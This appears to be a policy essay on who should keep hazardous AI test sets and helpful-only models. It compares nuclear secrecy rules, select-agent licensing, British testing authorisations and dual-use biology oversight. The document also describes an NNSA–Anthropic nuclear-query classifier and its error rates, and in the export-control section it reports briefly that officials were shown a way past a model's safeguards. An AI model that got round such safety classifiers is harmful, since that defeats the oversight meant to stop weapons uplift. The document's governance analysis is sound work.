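| How control ends | The Department of Energy declassifies it, in some cases jointly with the Defense Department; no automatic expiry | The information stops meeting the criteria, and the commission or the original decision-maker approves | The agency releases it, the legal basis lapses, or a preset date or event arrives |

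### One set of weapons questions under each regime

Suppose a private research group pays specialists to write 200 questions with reference answers, to test whether models know how to make weapons. Half the questions are about designing a nuclear device and half are about making a virus more dangerous.

To be a useful test, the nuclear half of the test set would probably have to contain Restricted Data, because testers learn little about whether a model knows the secrets from questions that the declassified literature answers fully. Former weapons scientists could not lawfully write better questions for a private client, because their duty of secrecy outlasts their employment. In the government's view, an outsider who reached the same answers by reasoning would have created secret documents in an unprotected office. The Department of Energy would decide which answers to control. Only cleared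 people with a need to know could then use them, and they would have to bring the model into a classified facility to test it. The answers would not be declassified automatically, even after 50 years.

The definition also depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who or what produced it, so a model's correct answer to such a question could be Restricted Data as well. The testers would have to protect the transcript as carefully as the answer key. A developer that happened to get the same answer from its own model could have a secret on its servers and no one on staff cleared to recognise it.

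The Atomic Energy Act does not cover the virus questions, because they are not about nuclear weapons or materials. The rules on Safeguards Information would apply only if the group had obtained something like a reactor's security plan. If the group used its own money and its own experts' knowledge, the government could not classify the questions or label them Controlled Unclassified Information, and the group could post the whole set online. Other laws punish people who teach weapon-making with the intent that someone commit a violent crime, but an overconfident research group has no such intent.

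An agency could change this by paying for the set. It could then classify the virus questions if disclosing them would damage national security, or treat them as controlled unclassified information if they fit a category on the Archives' list. Controlled status would require the group to protect the questions on its computers and share them only for a lawful government purpose, but a careless employee would be more likely to lose the group its contract than to go to prison. That is weak protection for questions that could help someone start an epidemic. Classification would protect them better, but it would shut out most of the virologists able to correct the answers.

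The rules for Safeguards Information are the closest model for controlling a hazardous test set. A similar law would define a narrow category, such as expert answers that give practical help with a weapon capable of mass casualties. It would require a background check and a reason for access, but no security clearance. It would bind private holders as well as contractors, and control would end when the answers no longer met the definition, perhaps because a textbook had printed them.

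The comparison has one serious weakness. Secret information about a reactor's defences originates at the plant, and the commission can attach conditions to the plant's licence. A virologist learns from journals and her own work, without a licence that could carry such conditions. A law that punished her for writing down what she knows would face a much harder test under the First Amendment's protection of free speech than a law against disclosing a plant's guard rota.

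### A nuclear filter built without sharing the secrets

A government can keep custody of secret information without holding everything made from it. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

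Each side had something it could not show the other. The NNSA had classified knowledge of which questions matter to a weapon builder, and Anthropic had its customers' conversations. The work went as follows:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, based on what its staff had learned from probing the models. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
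2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could run on conversations as they happened.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, without seeing any customer's conversation.
5. Anthropic adjusted the system in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

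The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly.

Those figures are good, but they are weaker evidence about false alarms than they seem. If the only errors were missed weapons queries, about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a test of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100 would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45 percent of the time. In real use, hardly anyone asks how to build a bomb, so at a 1 percent false alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber true ones.

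The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which analyses several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

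The project is still an encouraging model for custody. The NNSA kept its secrets, Anthropic got a working safeguard, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders have to take more on trust because they can't read the list or the test prompts.

The nuclear model may not transfer easily to biology. The knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous nuclear question is concentrated in a few national laboratories under one department, and the government has guarded it since the 1940s. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is spread across universities, companies and hospitals in many countries. A government agency could still write a list of warning signs, but it would have to recruit much of the expertise from outside, and the list might contain nothing a determined biologist did not already know.

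### Losing public scrutiny

A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The centre was expected to keep testing for the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of its public reports had described security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Senator Budd argued in a letter that such findings help businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

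In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since an adversary who could read it might work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But she objects to how much else is kept secret. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Academics and smaller companies cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She suspects that even a developer's own staff may not learn their model's result if they lack clearances. The law firm Skadden seems to have foreseen that problem, since Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to consider getting clearances for their staff.

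An agency can keep the test questions secret and still publish the conclusion. It could name the model, the date, the ability tested and the result, and a thief would learn nothing about how to attack a power grid. Congress could require these summaries and have auditors with security clearances check them against the full record. Companies are not very open either, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show.

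Outsiders can also use freedom of information law against a government, but not against a company. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for the August framework under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The suit has produced very little. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The government did have to disclose an index of the records, which no company has to produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index shows a seven-page framework dated 31 July and the legal grounds for withholding it, including classification.

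The reply works in principle, but in 2026 secrecy quickly spread from a benchmark that could help an attacker to the rules for taking part, most of which probably posed no such risk. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry worries that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the terms.

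### Classifying too much

Officials rarely get into trouble for withholding something harmless but may lose their careers for releasing something dangerous, so any secrecy regime will tend to grow. The best-known example from the nuclear regime is *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, prepared to print it, the government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had never had access to a secret document. The judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication while the case went on. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, whereas wrongly forbidding it would only curtail the magazine's freedom to publish.

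A researcher then found reports with related weapons information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, where officials had put them by mistake. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur historian of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. After these disclosures, the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the state can make a private person's own deductions secret, so that question remains open.

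AI test sets are a close parallel. Much of a biology test set consists of facts from journals that an expert has selected, corrected and put in order. The selection can be dangerous even when every fact is public. But if a law made such compilations secret from the moment they were written, graduate students could break it by taking detailed notes on published papers, and officials would spend their time tracking down documents that others could recreate.

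Supporters of government control can answer that the idea was sound but the boundary was badly drawn in this episode. Restricted Data covers a whole subject and has no expiry date. A narrower rule could apply only to finished sets of expert answers, require a written reason for each decision, and end control after, say, three years unless an official renewed it. It could also let holders appeal to someone outside the agency. These limits would reduce over-classification, but they would not have stopped Morland and would not stop a capable model from reaching the same conclusions from the same sources.

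### Shutting out foreign researchers

US security clearances generally go only to citizens, and a large share of AI researchers are not American. Moving a test set into a classified facility therefore excludes many of the people best able to improve it.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already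 known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the rules could cover foreign staff and contractors who reach a model through an internal tool.

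The government began to lift the ban in late June, when it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored general access to Fable, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities.

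Allied governments came under similar pressure in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a *Politico* report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so the request would have removed a second opinion that developers were already using.

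The nuclear regime is the best evidence that a government can keep information secret and still share it with foreign partners. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States shares some nuclear weapons information with Britain, although Restricted Data is among the most closely guarded information it has. A treaty could allow similar sharing of hazardous test sets. But the 1958 agreement took an unusually close alliance, and it helps officials and weapons laboratories, not an Indian virologist at a German university. A regime like the one for Safeguards Information would be better for her, because she could be vetted as an individual instead of being excluded for her nationality.

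### Political control

A few people could still use an unrestricted model to seize power if a ministry held it, and a government already has police, soldiers and surveillance systems. Anyone proposing government custody therefore has to explain who could refuse an improper order.

The US government's record from 2026 gives reason for concern. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, reports that a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. It adds that the June ban on foreign users raised the question of whether the same feud was behind it, which allies of the administration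 denied. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes another June directive, which lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly departs from its policy.

Independence inside the government has weakened too. By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Brennan Center also notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the classified benchmark, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. An agency in that condition would struggle to protect a hazardous test set even without political pressure. The Congressional Research Service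 adds that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Defenders of government custody can say that these are faults of one administration and of arrangements that rest on executive orders and contracts, which a president can change at will. Congress could create a body by statute, give its head a fixed term, fund it separately and let courts review its decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Anthropic, while obeying the June ban, said it accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

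A statute would help, though future officials could still ignore it or cut the agency's funding. Dividing the powers would be safer. The laboratories that hold nuclear secrets could keep the nuclear questions, a civilian tester could run them and publish the results, and a different authority could decide on releases. Developers could keep the weights. An improper order would need the cooperation of several institutions, at least one of which might refuse.

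## The case for a licensed network, and the model of select-agent rules

Dividing custody among several public bodies makes an improper order harder to carry out, but all of them still answer to one government. A licensed network would spread the material more widely. Any organisation that met published conditions, whether a university, company, nonprofit or government laboratory, could hold unfiltered models or hazardous test sets, or use them on somebody else's servers. US law already regulates select agents this way.

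The main argument for having several testers is that they find different faults. If Anthropic had hired only the least impressed of the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, it would have been reassured. Developers accept part of this argument, since the Frontier Model Forum lists independent methods and extra expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessments.

Licensed testers could also check each other's work. If two laboratories ask the same model the same questions and get very different scores, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. An evaluator tempted to soften a finding to please a developer would also know that a competitor might publish a harsher one.

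A network would also depend less on any one institution's goodwill. A cancelled check at Anthropic or a pause in CAISI's public reports would matter less if a dozen other licensed bodies were testing the same models.

A licence alone would not guarantee evaluators access to unfiltered models. Registration under the select-agent rules allows an American laboratory to possess the Ebola virus, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply the virus. Developers could likewise turn away any licensed evaluator they disliked unless a separate law required them to give access.

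Every extra holder is also another place to steal from. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each tester has a 40 percent chance of finding a given fault and each holder has a 2 percent chance of leaking its copy in a given year. Suppose also that testers work independently and that leaks are unrelated.

| Licensed holders | Chance that somebody finds the fault | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
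|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% |
| 230 | almost 100% | 99% |

Going from three holders to ten triples the risk of a leak but adds only about 21 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault. Real testers share training and methods, so they would miss many of the same things and the benefit would level off sooner. A sensible licensing office would therefore let very few organisations keep copies of the most dangerous material. It could license many more to use a model whose weights stayed with the developer.

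### How the select-agent rules work

The Federal Select Agent Program's account of its history begins with the 1995 arrest of a microbiologist who had obtained plague bacteria by mail. A court convicted him of fraud, because US law at the time did little to stop a private person from owning the bacteria. Congress first regulated shipments, then extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, handles threats to animals and crops.

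The select-agent rules start from a list of pathogens and toxins, which officials review at least every two years. It includes the Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and toxins such as ricin. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed several agents, effective January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that spread from livestock to people. Most entries name an agent, but one is defined by a property, covering any virus made by deliberately adding the original SARS virus's virulence genes to the virus that causes COVID-19.

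A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent has to register. Its application sets out the agents, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned work. Officials review the application, inspect the site and issue a certificate, which the laboratory typically has to renew at least every three years. The certificate covers only the work it describes. In 2024 the two agencies approved 960 amendments that needed their review, more than half of which changed the aims of existing research. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven new registrations approved that year came from a 2019 application.

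The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024. Of these, 36 percent were academic, 29 percent belonged to state or local governments, 17 percent were commercial, 13 percent were federal and 5 percent were private nonprofits. The total had mostly fallen since 2015. It may have fallen again since, because the three *Brucella* species removed from the select-agent list in January 2025 were the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC.

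Each entity appoints a responsible official, who has authority to act for it and must ensure it complies. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires this person to have a physical presence at the site, so an administrator can't do the job by video.

The FBI checks everyone who will have access, including the responsible official. It searches electronic records for specific legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful presence in the United States or links to a terrorist organisation. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, which lasts three years. The FBI identified 18 people as barred that year, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. The search can't detect someone with bad intentions and a clean record. But approval, unlike a security clearance, is open to most foreigners. Citizens of countries that the US government lists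 as sponsors of terrorism generally need permanent residence first.

The agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties form a group called Tier 1. President Obama ordered officials to create it in 2010 so that these agents would get the strictest precautions (CustomsMobile reproduces the order). The Federal Register's resulting rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), requires laboratories to assess each person's suitability before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and to keep watching for warning signs afterwards. Laboratories also need at least three physical barriers and an intruder detection system. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 entities had registered for Tier 1 agents.

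Laboratories keep an inventory of the agents they have in long-term storage. For each one, they record the strain, the number of vials or tubes they acquired, the source, and the building, room and freezer where it is kept. They also record who took material out, when, and for what purpose.

A laboratory needs approval before shipping a select agent, and only a registered entity may receive the agent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories completed 188.

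Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A laboratory that breaks the rules may agree to a plan of corrections, pay a fine or lose its registration, though none lost its registration that year. Officials also referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. Inspections depend on the federal budget. A 43-day lapse in funding in autumn 2025 limited the programme's work and delayed 19 inspection reports, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

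Registered laboratories have to report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. An unregistered hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample must also notify the programme and account for what it did with the material. The programme received 1,484 such notices in 2024, some from registered laboratories.

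### The GAO's criticism

The CDC and APHIS, which run the select-agent programme, both own laboratories that handle select agents. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) concluded that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The programme had never assessed the risks of this arrangement or checked whether its safeguards against conflicts of interest worked. Some experts and laboratory representatives also told GAO that inspectors might not be concentrating on the riskiest work, partly because nobody had formally identified it.

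The two departments in charge agreed with GAO's findings, and GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Under a written procedure from December 2017, the CDC and APHIS lead inspections of each other's laboratories. The head of the APHIS side now communicates directly with the APHIS administrator's office. An outside review in 2019 produced eight more recommendations, and a senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks from then on. Officials now use scores based on a laboratory's size, agents and past violations to help schedule inspections.

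These changes helped, but the two agencies still inspect each other, so each has some reason to be lenient. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens, which is the better model for AI. A licensing office inside CAISI would judge evaluators while CAISI itself tested models, and an office run by an industry body would answer to the companies whose models the evaluators criticise.

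Everyone could come to depend on the goodwill of a single office, even an independent one. An evaluator that embarrassed the government might wait years for its renewal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) lets laboratories request a review when officials deny, suspend or revoke a registration. AI evaluators would need at least the same right, along with a deadline for decisions and an appeal to a court.

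### A licence for an AI evaluator

A hypothetical nonprofit with 15 staff wants a copy of a developer's helpful-only model and 200 virology questions with expert answers. A licence based on the select-agent rules might look like this.

| Select-agent rule | Version for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| List of agents | Helpful-only models above a set level of ability, and expert answers on certain weapons topics |
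| Registration | An application naming the staff, the computers and the planned tests, then an inspection before any material arrives |
| Responsible official | One employee on site with authority to stop any test |
| FBI check | The same check for everyone who can send prompts to the model or open the answers |
| Tier 1 extras | Continuing suitability checks, and a second person's approval to open the answer key or move the weights |
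| Inventory | A record of every authorised copy and every session |
| Approved transfers | The developer sends the model only after the licensing office agrees |
| Incident reports | Immediate notice of a leak, misuse of access or containment failure |

Several of these rules would work as well for files as for viruses. The FBI can check a programmer as easily as a microbiologist, and a named official with real authority is useful in any organisation. A version of the hospital rule would let an unlicensed tester who unexpectedly got dangerous instructions from an ordinary model stay within the law by reporting and deleting them.

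An inventory would protect AI models and test sets much less well than it protects pathogens. Counting vials has never fully protected living agents, because a thief can take a tiny sample of a bacterial culture and grow more while the number of vials stays the same. But growing a dangerous pathogen takes equipment, skill and some risk to the thief, whereas copying a file takes seconds and doesn't change the inventory.

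The same problem arises when a licence ends. A laboratory that leaves the select-agent programme must document that it destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity, but the nonprofit could offer no equivalent proof. Officials sometimes lose track even of physical stocks. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes an official notice reporting at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003.

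A list of named items also suits pathogens better than models. The anthrax bacterium is about as dangerous as it was ten years ago. If officials listed the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 by name, the entry would not cover its successor, and would keep restricting the old model even after equally capable ones were free to download. Reviewing the list every two years would be far too slow to keep it current.

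Officials could instead define the entry by a property, as they did for the modified COVID-19 virus, and cover any model that gives biologists more than a certain uplift. But measuring the uplift might require the helpful-only version, so evaluators might have to handle a model before anyone knew whether they needed a licence for it. Officials could avoid this by treating every new leading model as listed until a test cleared it, but that would restrict some harmless models.

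The definition would also have to include ordinary weights, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. This adds few holders for a closed model, since the developer and its partners already guard the weights, but everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model above the threshold would need a licence. No office could enforce that, so in practice licensing could cover only closed models.

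Quantity limits don't help much either. A researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, because the harm a poison can do depends on the amount. This reasoning doesn't carry over to models, since a single copy is enough to make any number of others. The amount of use may be a better measure. The nonprofit might need a few thousand prompts for its tests, so a licence could set a limit and require an explanation for any more. A developer can enforce such a limit if the model stays on its servers, but not once the nonprofit has the weights.

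Delays in approval would do more damage in AI testing than they do in biology. A laboratory that waits five years for approval can still do useful work on anthrax, but hardly anybody would want to test a five-year-old AI model. The office would therefore have to license the evaluator in advance for a whole class of material, then approve each new transfer within days.

A licence also has force only if holding the material without one is illegal. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. Congress could probably make a similar rule for the weights of the most capable closed models, which only a few companies can produce. The First Amendment would make it much harder to ban possession of the 200 virology answers. Select-agent rules therefore suit unfiltered models better than they suit test sets, even though test sets are easier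 to copy.

### Rules for AI evaluators so far

American rules have begun to create work for outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord in which AI companies promised to have outsiders assess their safety controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six signatories have since accepted. By 31 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

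The commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish. The dated promises are all about what the developers will do, and none limits what an auditor may keep or sets a standard for protecting it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and could gain from strict entry requirements, but the objection is sound. An agreement cannot work as a licence unless it defines who counts as an auditor, because a licensing office has to know whom to refuse. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. Those measures would make the findings more believable but would do little to stop a well-qualified firm from leaving a helpful-only model on a badly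 protected server.

From 2028, Illinois law SB 315 will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. A statute depends less on companies' goodwill than a voluntary accord does, because a company that tires of audits cannot simply stop them. But an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without access to a helpful-only model, so a legal duty to accept audits does not necessarily require the company to provide one.

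AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, which readers can use to judge how far to trust a result. It is not a licence, because the forum has no legal power to decide who may hold restricted material, inspect evaluators or fine one that loses a copy.

Any network that included foreign evaluators would need common conditions across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Its guide to best practice calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The members could in time recognise each other's licences, so that an evaluator approved in Singapore would not have to start again in Canada.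 For now, an evaluator's contract with each developer mostly determines what material the evaluator may keep and how it must protect that material.

### When holding the material is itself a crime

In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. To find out whether an image model will produce them, a tester has to ask it to, and if the safeguards fail, the tester then has an illegal image. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that developers could face prosecution for this even if they were trying to make the model safer.

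The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence and a way to authorise tests. It bans making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", which is any program, file or service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says that offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. It also says the offence is not aimed at AI developers.

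That assurance probably covers a general image model with its filters switched off, because nobody made or adapted it for this purpose. Any abuse images it produced would still be illegal. The assurance is less reassuring for a tester who wants to know how easily an offender could adapt the model, because the most direct way to find out is to adapt one. The act provides a defence for people acting to prevent or investigate crime, but the tester would have to prove it in court after being charged. Directors who agreed to the experiment could also be personally liable.

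Authorisation in advance would remove that uncertainty. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduces a defence for authorised people who test technology for such material. The government expected to authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such images online and works to get them removed. The amendments described in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extend the scheme to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

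According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, the original bill let ministers authorise tests of image generators and related activities, expressly including the retention of information. The replacement also lets them create defences to other offences that an authorised tester might otherwise commit. The mention of retention matters for custody because ministers had recognised that a tester needs permission to keep the results as well as to run the test.

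The act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. The image-generator offence was still not in force anywhere in the United Kingdom in late August. The act lets ministers create the testing defence through regulations, so it protects a tester only once ministers have made those regulations and authorised that tester. Anyone else who generates abuse images in a test still risks prosecution.

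Once it is working, the British scheme will resemble the select-agent programme more closely than anything in the accord or AEF-1 does. Possession is a crime for almost everyone, and the state exempts approved bodies for a stated purpose. The existing ban makes licensing much easier, because hardly anyone can object that a new rule stops legitimate work. A government that wanted to license helpful-only models would have to create a ban as well.

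American federal law also forbids possession of sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that a viewer could not tell from a photograph of a real child. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), so Congress passed narrower rules the following year, including a separate offence for obscene images of children. The possession law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defence might protect an employee who comes across an image by accident, but not a team that deliberately generates hundreds to measure a failure rate.

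The American possession statute has no equivalent of Britain's power to authorise testers, which would limit what an international network could share. British authorisation would not protect a tester who sent the images to a colleague in California, and the colleague could be committing a crime by keeping them. The two could compare failure rates, but the images would have to stay in Britain.

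## The case for an independent steward, and the lessons of dual-use life science

A licensing office can choose who holds an answer key, but every organisation it approves may end up with a copy. An independent steward would hold the key itself and release material in tiers to applicants it had vetted. Because the steward would neither build AI models nor run an intelligence service, it would have no product that a bad test result could hurt and no use of its own for a list of unpatched weaknesses.

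Suppose the steward held 200 virology questions with expert answers. Anyone could read a description of the test and each model's score. A researcher who proved her identity might see sample questions, and one with a suitable project might get all 200. Only a handful of people would see the answers. Classifying the set would shut most of these readers out entirely, and a developer that held it would have little reason to help its critics. The Indian virologist in Germany, who could not get an American clearance, could apply to the steward on the same terms as anyone else.

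Life scientists have argued about independent stewards for years. They use the term "dual-use research of concern" for research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In 2012 they needed a steward for two papers on bird flu, but none existed.

### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 influenza spreads mainly among birds. By early 2012 it had infected about 600 known people and killed roughly 60 percent of them, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether a few mutations could make it spread between people. They worked with ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

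Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the hybrid also spread through the air. In 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

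The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. It thought a pandemic of such a deadly virus would be so harmful that even a small chance of misuse outweighed the benefit of giving everyone the details.

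The board could only advise. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider removing details from the papers if the government found a way to send the full versions to scientists with a good reason to see them. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, for instance, wanted to look for the mutations in their own samples.

Nobody found a way to restrict access to the full papers in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu researchers. They could not see how to set up restricted sharing quickly, because somebody would first have to decide who would keep the papers and who could read them. They favoured publishing everything after a delay.

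American law made the problem harder. A presidential directive of 1985 says that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it, which left officials no option between open publication and classification. A federal agency that kept the full papers might have had to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Export controls could also apply to sending the details abroad.

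In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made clear that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The board also heard more about how the findings could help track the virus in nature. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

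Nobody tried restricted sharing of the research, so the episode does not prove that such sharing cannot work, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The plan failed because it required inventing a custodian, an access rule and a legal basis within a few weeks, during a public row. The board also came in late, after the teams had finished their experiments, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and editors and reviewers had received the manuscripts. A group that commissions a hazardous test set can avoid these problems by deciding who will keep the answers before anyone writes them.

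### American oversight since 2012

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Funding agencies had to check projects that combined any of 15 agents and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A companion policy of 2014 made universities and other institutions set up their own committees to review such work. From 2017 the health department also reviewed proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous before it funded the work.

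*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from a RAND biosecurity centre, notes that the advisory board itself admitted these policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. It also reports a complaint that the government has rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, although it set the board up partly for that purpose.

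A 2024 policy merged the rules and covered more pathogens. It required researchers to identify work that might fall under the policy, their institution's committee to review it, and the funding agency to make the final decision. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement.

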